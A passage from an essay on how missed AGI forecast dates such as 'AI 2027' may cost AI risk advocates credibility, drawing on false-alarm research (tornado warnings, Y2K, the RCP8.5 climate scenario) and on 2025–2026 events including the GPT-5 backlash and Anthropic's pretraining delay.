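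In the same experiment, people treated the forecast as advice and judged the adviser by the result, which is more worrying for people who give planning dates. The financial adviser had given only a probability, but Collins and Mandel asked how clearly the adviser had seemed to recommend investing or not investing. Credibility depended strongly on whether this implied advice had turned out well. Once the researchers took that into account, the accuracy of the probability had almost no further connection with credibility.

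"Prepare for AGI by 2027" is explicit advice, so people may judge it even more by its results. A minister who commits money and political goodwill to preparations, then sees no AGI, may feel like the investor who bought the shares and lost. Telling him that 15% was a sensible estimate may not impress him much. He is more likely to forgive the adviser if the preparations turned out to be useful anyway, like the protections against theft in Hobbhahn's plan. But this is an inference from an online survey about a made-up investment, and ministers have more time and better information than the respondents.

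A forecast's wording, as well as its probability, can affect how wrong it later seems. Jenkins and Harris (2018) reported in a poster, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, that people thought a forecast less correct when its wording drew attention away from what later happened. The effect was larger for high probabilities. If 2027 passes without AGI, "AGI is possible by 2027" may therefore sound more mistaken than "AGI is not certain by 2027", because the first draws attention to AGI arriving and the second to its absence.

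### What false alarms do to people's behaviour

An advocate needs people to act on the next warning, which isn't quite the same as needing them to find the advocate credible. In the volcano experiment, the wording changed how credible the expert seemed but had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to evacuate the city. Many said they would leave just in case.

Weather warnings let researchers study real behaviour because so many of them are false alarms. In 2008 about 75% of American tornado warnings were false alarms, so a typical warning had about a 25% chance of being right, similar to the adviser's 20% claim.

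*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. The study compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes since 1986 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, controlling for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between places, was associated with 12–29% more deaths. The study does not show what individuals thought when they heard a siren, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

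Surveys have produced more confusing results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict what its residents believed the rate was, so it is hard to say why they behaved differently. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate, whether because of false alarms or missed tornadoes, trusted the weather service less and were less willing to respond.

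For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no such fall in response. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would do so. Perhaps people who take tornadoes seriously pay more attention to warnings and so notice more of the failures. We can't tell from the surveys whether that's the reason, but they show that a long run of false alarms needn't make people complacent.

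*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and faced a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature dropped below freezing. Some groups received more false alarms than others. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the false alarms had a significant but moderate effect on the behaviour of the 354 participants.

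People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing made them follow the advice more often and decide better. This seems to have helped because they could see that the advice could be good even if no ice formed. A council officer who knows there was a 30% chance of ice has no reason to feel misled when there is none.

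These studies suggest that people will probably respond somewhat less to warnings after a missed AGI date, but they don't support predicting that people will stop listening. The studies measured reactions to a single weather service or decision aid, whereas a missed AGI date may also affect trust in advocates who never named that date.

### How an AGI date differs from a tornado warning

A missed AGI date may affect an ordinary voter more than a false tornado warning affects someone in Oklahoma. The Oklahoman may hear dozens of warnings and learn roughly how often they come true, so one false alarm is just one case among many. The voter may hear only one or two AGI dates in ten years, so a single miss could be her only evidence of how reliable they are.

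A tornado warning is also easy to check, because people know within the hour whether the tornado came and can see the damage if it did. An AGI forecast is harder to check because people disagree about what would count as AGI. DeepMind, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project each use a different standard.

Suppose that in December 2027 an AI can do all the research at a leading AI company but can't yet replace most accountants. Two people heard the adviser's headline as a 90% prediction, and both began with 50% trust in the adviser. One decides that this AI is AGI, so his trust rises to 98%. The other decides it isn't, so her trust falls to 9%. Both reasoned correctly from the same events, but they now disagree sharply about the adviser. Each will probably suspect the other of changing the definition of AGI after the fact. Similar disputes arise over whether a climate deadline has passed.

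AGI forecasters have one advantage over tornado forecasters. AGI arrives slowly enough that people can watch AI become more capable from month to month. If AI can do far more at the end of 2027 than it could at the beginning, a reasonable listener may think the adviser was early rather than making things up. In the formula, an alarmist's warnings carry no information, so visible progress in the direction the adviser described is evidence that her warnings did carry some.

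False alarms about AGI may also do more harm than false tornado warnings. Taking shelter from a tornado takes half an hour, but preparing for AGI may mean new laws, spending and restrictions on a profitable industry, so officials who feel misled could resent it for longer. A correct warning also helps less. Tornado survivors have good reason to heed the next siren, but if AGI arrives in a world that isn't ready for it, the adviser may gain credibility too late to use it. For an adviser who wants governments to prepare, keeping their trust before AGI arrives therefore matters more than the trust she would gain by being proved right.

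### When a warning prevents what it warned of

The year named in a warning can also pass without disaster because people acted on the warning. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent what is usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When 1 January 2000 came, very little broke, and many people decided that the "millennium bug", or Y2K, had been a false alarm.

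People still disagree about whether the spending on Y2K repairs was justified. Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and some other countries spent much less and seem to have suffered little more. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Some failures still occurred, including in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. That case shows that the fault could hurt people, but not that every repair was worth the money.

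The formula can represent a warning like this if it uses two probabilities. Suppose the adviser says a disaster has a 90% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people do. People act, and no disaster happens that year. If the adviser is informed, that outcome had a 90% chance, so trust in her falls only from 50% to 48%. But someone who thinks the action achieved nothing will use the 90% figure for disaster, which gave that outcome only a 10% chance, and his trust will fall to 9%. People who disagree about whether the action worked will therefore disagree about how far to trust the adviser.

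An alarmist can make the same defence. If she warns of disaster every year and people are always doing something about it, no quiet year can show that she was wrong. The defence is much more convincing when the speaker said beforehand which action would be enough, and when there is an unprepared country or company to compare with. Some countries did less about Y2K, but there may be no such comparison for AGI, since one company could change the situation for everyone.

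After a missed date, advocates can't defend most planning advice by saying that the preparations prevented AGI. Protecting AI models from theft and writing an emergency plan make a government readier for AGI, but only a deliberate slowdown could stop AGI from arriving.

Axios reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. If governments adopted the plan and 2027 passed without the advances the group had forecast, it could fairly say that its forecast had never been tested, but someone who distrusted the group would see that as an excuse.

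### Could a slowdown excuse a quiet 2027?

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, did slow down slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive rejected a halt to AI development but argued for slowing it enough to "navigate it safely". The company had already delayed pretraining its next model, the first major stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of the files that hold it.

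Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). ABC News' headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), was right to say "delays" this time, because Anthropic had a plan and postponed it. But someone who half remembers that headline in January 2028 might well think that AGI itself would have come on time if Anthropic hadn't held it back.

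The AI Futures Project's own figures rule that out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect. The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research and development continues in the meantime. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was measuring the delay against his company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was measuring it against when dangerous AI would arrive.

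Anthropic also promised a waiting period. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated how far each version would push back two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that matches top experts |
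|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself. The longer wait would have to begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Lifland called this a generous assumption.

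The table also shows how large a miss each slowdown could explain. Suppose someone forecast that AI would match top experts by 31 December 2027. The pretraining delay might explain an arrival on 2 January 2028, and the 14-day wait might explain one in late January. A miss of a year would be far too large for either to explain. The 60–90-day wait could explain an arrival as late as May, but as of early December 2026 it is only a proposal.

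One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making its models more capable to making them safer, which may add to the estimate of two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and judged that Amodei was offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would delay progress by at most 84 days.

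Lifland campaigns for a much longer pause, so he benefits now from calling Anthropic's slowdown small. But he is also a forecaster whose group expects decisive events in 2027, so in 2028 he would benefit from having called it large. The group's November forecast assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Before the year began, he published an estimate of two or three days, which is too short to count as substantial. That makes it very hard for the group to use Anthropic's delay as an excuse later.

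Anthropic would have even less excuse for missing its own forecast of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, because the statement on its website did not depend on the pace of development. Even counting the whole six weeks in Anthropic's favour would only move Greenblatt's test from the start of July 2027 to the middle of August.

If governments imposed a long pause, the condition in the AI Futures Project's November forecast would no longer hold, so a missed date should not change a fair listener's trust in the group. But readers who had seen only the title would learn of the condition after the date was missed, when it would sound like an excuse.

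## What dated warnings have cost AI risk advocates so far

The year 2027 has not begun, so nobody can yet measure how much trust AI risk advocates will lose if it ends without AGI. But some harm is already on record. In August 2025, two White House advisers dismissed the idea that AGI was near, and by December some researchers who had never named a near date were complaining that people held one against them. Some advocates fear a larger loss in 2028, and the events of 2026 have made it harder to predict whether that will happen.

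### A worry from 2023

In 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists and company heads signed warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies such risks, worried online that these efforts "may have been too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, but colleagues outside the field seemed to have concluded from the news that experts thought it was close.

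He imagined people looking back from 2028, when AI has brought benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 is starting to look silly. He compared this to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the dangers of growth in population and industry that many people remember as a false alarm. But in his scenario the danger is only then becoming acute, and the politicians who spoke up in 2023 are too embarrassed to do so again.

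On this account, listeners infer from an urgent tone that the danger is close, and they feel misled when a few years pass without it, even if nobody named a year such as 2028. Leaving the year out of a warning may therefore protect the speaker less than one would hope.

One commenter replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counterargument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another commenter disagreed, expecting that if AI was impressive and useful and had done no large-scale harm, people would say the "doomers" had tried to slow down something wonderful. Both predictions turned out to be partly right, though the second did so sooner.

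### August 2025: "proven wrong" with two years to go

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model felt like a PhD-level expert in every subject. Many people expected a big step towards AGI, but the model was a modest improvement and the launch went badly. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* listed a broken router (the part that decides which version of the model answers), tight usage limits and an unpopular change of personality. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that OpenAI brought back an older model after users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and that Altman conceded the company had made a mess of the launch.

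Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced his argument. Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well and their makers kept overtaking one another. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased that five big American companies were competing and that none had a monopoly, though he acknowledged that this could change.

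Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" in a post quoted by Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

None of the well-known AGI dates had passed, so neither man was reacting to a missed one. *AI 2027* was four months old, and its scenario has AI fully automating coding only around the start of 2027. Anthropic had named late 2026 or early 2027. A disappointing model in August 2025 was some evidence against these forecasts, since anyone who expects very fast progress should be a little surprised by a small step, but the evidence was weak. Transformer pointed out that GPT-5 was not much bigger than earlier models, so there was no reason to expect a leap, and that its score matched the trend METR had measured in the length of tasks AI could complete.

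Sacks had a stronger case about competition. In November 2026 Amodei still described the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. But close competition is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, since five companies can approach it at about the same pace. Krishnan's claim is harder to assess because he gave no year. He was right if "imminent" meant within six months, but GPT-5 could not have settled whether AGI would arrive in the next few years, the period that matters for most laws and budgets.

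The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long criticised the methods behind today's AI, drew a similar conclusion. He wrote in the New York Times that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote" and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, presented Sacks's argument to Fortune's readers as a reason to think that humans were still in control.

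Transformer predicted that policymakers would now feel less urgency to prepare for AI that transforms society. By December, Kokotajlo thought AI policy was "getting worse" and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". But advocates had some success in California, which had passed SB 53 even though a technology trade association had urged the governor to oppose it. Obsolete describes SB 53 as the first major American AI safety bill.

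### Paying for other people's dates

The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete interviewed 20 people working on AI safety and governance for *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, an article MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. Most said their timelines had become slightly longer over the previous year. Several objected that critics mocked them for predicting AGI any day now, when their case had never depended on AGI being so close. The danger "isn't about imminence", said Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote a well-known book on keeping AI under control. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should already be working on it.

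Toner also told the magazine that very short timelines could be leading to a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She worried that people who cared about AI safety but had never given a short timeline would lose credibility too. Advocates share a reputation when an audience sees them as one group, so one speaker's error lowers trust in the others.

Toner was predicting future harm, but the AI researcher David Krueger complained in the same article that people who heard he worked on AI safety already assigned him views he did not hold, including the belief that dangerous AI was very close. Kokotajlo, whose scenario had done much to spread that impression, said he had expected such critics.

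A written example from the same month is El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which discusses *AI 2027* together with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the paper's abstract, both works assert that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". But *AI 2027* includes an ending in which things turn out well, and its authors disagreed by years about the date. The book's prediction is conditional, as its title shows. El Louadi combined the near date from *AI 2027* with the near-certainty of disaster from the book, and attributed the combined claim to both works.

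This kind of mistake can reduce trust in a careful speaker more than any error of her own. Suppose a colleague of the adviser has publicly given AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. On the assumptions used earlier for the adviser, if 2027 ends without AGI, a listener's trust in this colleague should fall only from 50% to 49%. If he assumes she shared the headline's 90% estimate, it falls to 9%.

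Judging advocates together is sometimes fair. They read the same evidence and often praise one another's forecasts, so when one forecast is badly wrong, there is reason to check the others. Some advocates have also made bold claims. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told a journalist in 2025, "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". He attached no probability to that claim, and people may reasonably hold him to it, though they have less reason to hold Russell or Toner to it.

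### An insider who had the wrong impression

In June 2025, a writer known as Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028* on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. Valentine had belonged to that community since 2011. The post proposed that if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did in 2025, the community should stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a share falls to a set price. The aim was to agree on the test before anyone had to explain a missed date.

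Valentine suspected that the danger always seemed to be growing but never arrived, like an auditory illusion in which a tone seems to climb forever. Valentine suggested that some people might be expressing an old private pain through their fear of AI, though AI could still be a real problem, and admitted that this explanation would be hard to prove or disprove. Valentine also pointed out that if the predictions in *AI 2027* failed, supporters could say that the publicity had changed the outcome and carry on exactly as before.

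The first commenter to reply said that 2028 was the wrong year. Most people the commenter knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not count against about 80% of the forecasts on record. Valentine answered, "I honestly didn't know that." Nearly everything Valentine heard was about AGI in the next few years. Valentine got that impression despite 14 years in the community, so an official who reads one article a month is very likely to get it too.

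Participants in the discussion also explained how the impression formed. Another participant pointed out that the near-term scenarios had their own websites, animation and a YouTube video, and that people in AI safety had mostly received them well. The first commenter agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines. He thought there was a good reason for this, because if AGI comes soon, people need to act now. But he expected many people to conclude that the community had confidently predicted short timelines, and "unfortunate social accounting" to follow. Someone else doubted that good reasons explained the coverage at all, since near dates spread more easily whether or not they deserve attention.

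When Valentine asked whether the date in *AI 2027* was chosen to frighten people, one co-author answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He now put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50%. His answer rules out, at least for him, the charge that the date was a tactic.

Near dates may also have done harm inside the community. Valentine described exhaustion and a habit of excusing bad behaviour because the end was near. One commenter said that burnout was a big reason for choosing to work at a calmer pace. Another quoted an argument that if funders all agree AGI will come within ten years, a project that would help in 30 years but not in ten gets nothing, even if the consensus is right about the most likely date. These are individual accounts, and nobody in the discussion measured how common the problems were. One participant, however, wrote that he had worked about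 as hard as he could since 2015 and would do so even if AGI were 15 years further off.

By the end of the exchange, at least one critic understood Valentine to have dropped the proposal. Complaints about receding dates continued elsewhere. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, addressed to the effective altruism movement, which has put much money and effort into AI safety, noted that forecasters on Metaculus had moved their AGI date from 2030 to 2033 within a year. The writer saw nothing wrong with moving a date once, but thought people who did so repeatedly should go back to the fundamentals and see whether they still reach the same conclusion. That is sound advice, but the best-known forecasts soon began to move earlier.

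### Did near dates make the companies richer?

Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that advocates who wanted to slow AI down sped it up, because they gave AI companies free publicity by announcing that AGI was close. In his account, the advocates seemed independent of the companies and had influence in Washington, so officials believed them and came to see language models as vital to the nation. He thinks this helps explain why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control.

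Marcus also warns of "a boy-who-cried-wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". This is in tension with the other complaint, that officials believed the warnings too readily, because here they won't believe the next one. Both complaints can be right only if officials believe the warnings at first and are disappointed later.

There is little evidence for the first complaint. By August 2025 the president's own AI advisers were publicly rejecting the idea of imminent AGI while still treating AI as a race that America had to win. Hegseth may have believed AGI was imminent, but a defence department can want AI for surveillance and drones without expecting it to become AGI. The companies also had plenty of other publicity, since their chief executives were naming early dates themselves and customers were paying for the products. Early dates from outsiders probably helped the companies a little,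 but nobody has shown how much.

Marcus begins his essay with a post by Tegmark that he calls absurd and "perhaps not representative of all doomers". He then blames "doomers" in general for most of what follows, which is the treatment Krueger complained about. Marcus's own views show how little we can infer about a person's policies from his timeline. He considered forecasts of AGI within two to three years laughable, but he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety because even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

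A version of his charge was still circulating in September 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argued that when people inside AI companies warn of extinction, they are claiming that their own work is extremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Sacks made nearly the opposite complaint in January, when he warned that the "doomer mindset" could lose America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). The two complaints are hard to reconcile, although different audiences may have heard the same warning in these two ways.

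### What happened to the forecasts

The August 2025 backlash rested on the belief that AI was progressing more slowly than the doomers had said. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and careers, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone had forecast too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

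| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
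| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most people's. When he published an article in March 2025 on the case for AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing AI executives' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the rate of progress. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70–90% of its pace.

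Todd was grading his own work and had an interest in defending it, but he lists his misses and most of the numbers are easy to check. His findings show that the critics of August 2025 misjudged the direction in which the forecasts would be wrong, and that over the next year the people who expected slow progress were further off than the people they were mocking. The findings do not show that AGI will arrive in 2027. A model can pass every test in the table and still be unable to run a company, and Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP so far, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

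### Public worry and new rules in 2026

Warnings with near dates do not seem to have done lasting damage in the United States, where in late 2026 the public had not lost interest and the government had not stopped listening. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

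The Trump administration's approach to AI had also changed by June 2026, ten months after one of its advisers called imminent AGI a harmful distraction. That month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

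Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and any two members can introduce a bill, but Sanders and Casar were willing to put their names to one of the most drastic demands an AI risk advocate could make.

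This rules out the strongest version of the claim, that the backlash shut advocates out of politics for good. But the backlash may still have made Washington less willing to prepare between August 2025 and the following summer, and if AI advances as quickly as Todd found, ten months is a long time to lose. Nobody knows what the administration would have done if GPT-5 had impressed people or if *AI 2027* had used a later year.

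The polls also measure fear of AI rather than trust in the people who warn about it. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. The audience disliked AI enough to attend, but they laughed at the doomers when Wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with campaigners against extinction from AI.

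### How much of this was about dates?

The forecast dates were one of several factors in August 2025, and probably not the most important. Altman had oversold GPT-5, and OpenAI had bungled its release. The administration had already made up its mind about regulation, as Vance's speech to the Paris summit in February 2025 had shown, so Sacks and Krishnan did not need a failed forecast to oppose the advocates. The near dates gave them a simple way to say that the advocates had been wrong.

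Industry would have kept lobbying with or without the dates. Sacks's case in January 2026 would have been just as strong if every advocate had named 2045, because a country can lose a race by being too cautious no matter when the race ends.

Dated warnings also contributed little to the recovery of 2026. That September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call to slow AI down. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), whose headline calls it unnatural for such bitter rivals to agree, traced the alarm to a series of hacking incidents involving AI models. It concluded that the models responsible were badly trained rather than too clever, and asked whether the companies were controlling a risk or protecting themselves. In the same month, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The reaction was so large that Lichtenberg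 (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, tried to explain why so many earlier warnings had not had the same effect.

On 14 September, two left-wing American publications ran articles that drew nearly opposite conclusions from all this. In The Nation, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) took the recent reports of harm as a reason to be afraid and regulate aggressively. In The Intercept, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objected that the choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Lennard objected to the subject of the warnings, so advocates could not have met the objection by choosing a later year.

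Many voters' fears about AI don't depend on a date, so a forecaster who moves AGI from 2028 to 2030 won't reassure someone worried about her job in 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters had, on balance, a worse opinion of AI than of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high among their concerns about AI.

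Wennerberg also attributes the laughter to advocates being bad at talking to outsiders, and he contrasts two safety researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade, in a tone that Wennerberg thought would suit a fun fact about the office. Buck Shlegeris gave about a 20% chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year, but with so many dry qualifications that readers could miss the threat. Shlegeris's year ends in November 2027. By his own estimate it will probably pass without disaster, and anyone who forgets the 20% can then cite his warning as another failed prediction.

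### The cost of sounding too relaxed

A speaker can also lose trust by naming a date that is too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. A listener who had trusted Todd and another forecaster equally, and had heard the other forecaster say 35%, should now favour that forecaster by five to one.

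Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". At the start of 2026, a writer in The Argument, an online magazine, reviewed people's AI predictions for 2025 and was struck by how badly many had done. The writer blamed people's habit of concluding that AI could not matter to the economy because they hated it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether these misses have reduced trust in the sceptics. The sceptics may well lose less trust than the people who named 2027, because critics can declare a forecast wrong once its year has passed. "Not imminent" has no such deadline, and a sceptic who was wrong about mathematics can move on to what AI still can't do. That doesn't mean later dates are safer for the public. An early alarm may lead people to spend money on preparations they don't yet need, but they may have no time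 to prepare at all if the alarm comes too late.

Advocates faced this choice in 2025. In December, when many of his colleagues' timelines were growing longer, the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told MIT Technology Review, "Thank God we have more time." Suppose the adviser, tired of hearing that she had predicted AGI for 2027, had felt the same relief and told the committee that being ready by 2035 would be enough. She would have avoided the jokes for most of a year. But after METR's report in November 2026, she would have had to go back and ask ministers to prepare in months for something she had said was nine years away.

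## How climate science and epidemic planning met the same problem

Climate scientists and epidemiologists often publish scenarios that they don't expect to happen, and people were mistaking these for predictions long before anyone named a year for AGI. Some of the dates in these scenarios have now passed, and governments have had time to react to what they took to be failed forecasts.

### A worst case called "business as usual"

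Before researchers can use a climate model to estimate future warming, they have to specify how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In 2011 researchers published four standard emissions pathways so that modelling groups could compare results. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that human emissions would be trapping by 2100. The IPCC estimated in 2013 that under this pathway the world would be about 4.3°C warmer than before industrialisation by the last two decades of the century.

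RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy and was at roughly the 90th percentile of no-policy scenarios in the scientific literature. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped design such scenarios, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*).

Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which sounds like where we are heading if nothing changes. The label was already common when Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, pointed out that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blamed poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The modellers knew of many other futures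 without climate policy, some with emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, a much milder pathway. The climate scientists worked with four pathways and could easily mistake the highest for what would happen if governments did nothing.

The label therefore dropped the conditions that governments adopt no climate policy and that fossil fuel use then grows faster than most modellers expected. Some scientists writing for other scientists dropped them too, so working in a neighbouring field gave them little protection against the mistake.

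RCP8.5 also looked less extreme in 2011 than it does now. Global emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions roughly followed the pathway until the early 2010s, when their growth flattened. In 2017 the researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the fivefold increase in coal use that RCP8.5 required by 2100 was "exceptionally unlikely".

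Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters took the argument to a much larger audience in January 2020, with a comment in Nature asking their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing.

The replies disagreed about how much this mattered. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to stop saying "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario. The scenario's total emissions up to then were within 1% of actual emissions, and the paper found that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. This contradicts Hausfather and Peters less directly than it seems to, because a scenario can match past emissions closely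 and still be a poor guide to 2100, just as *AI 2027* could be nearly right about 2025 and wrong about how its story ends.

The climate scientist Michael Mann worried about how people would use the correction. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he pointed out that a Wall Street Journal article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Later events showed that his fear was reasonable. But Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had already published the main objection to RCP8.5, so opponents of climate policy could have found it even if Nature had not published the correction.

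### Should a scenario come with a probability?

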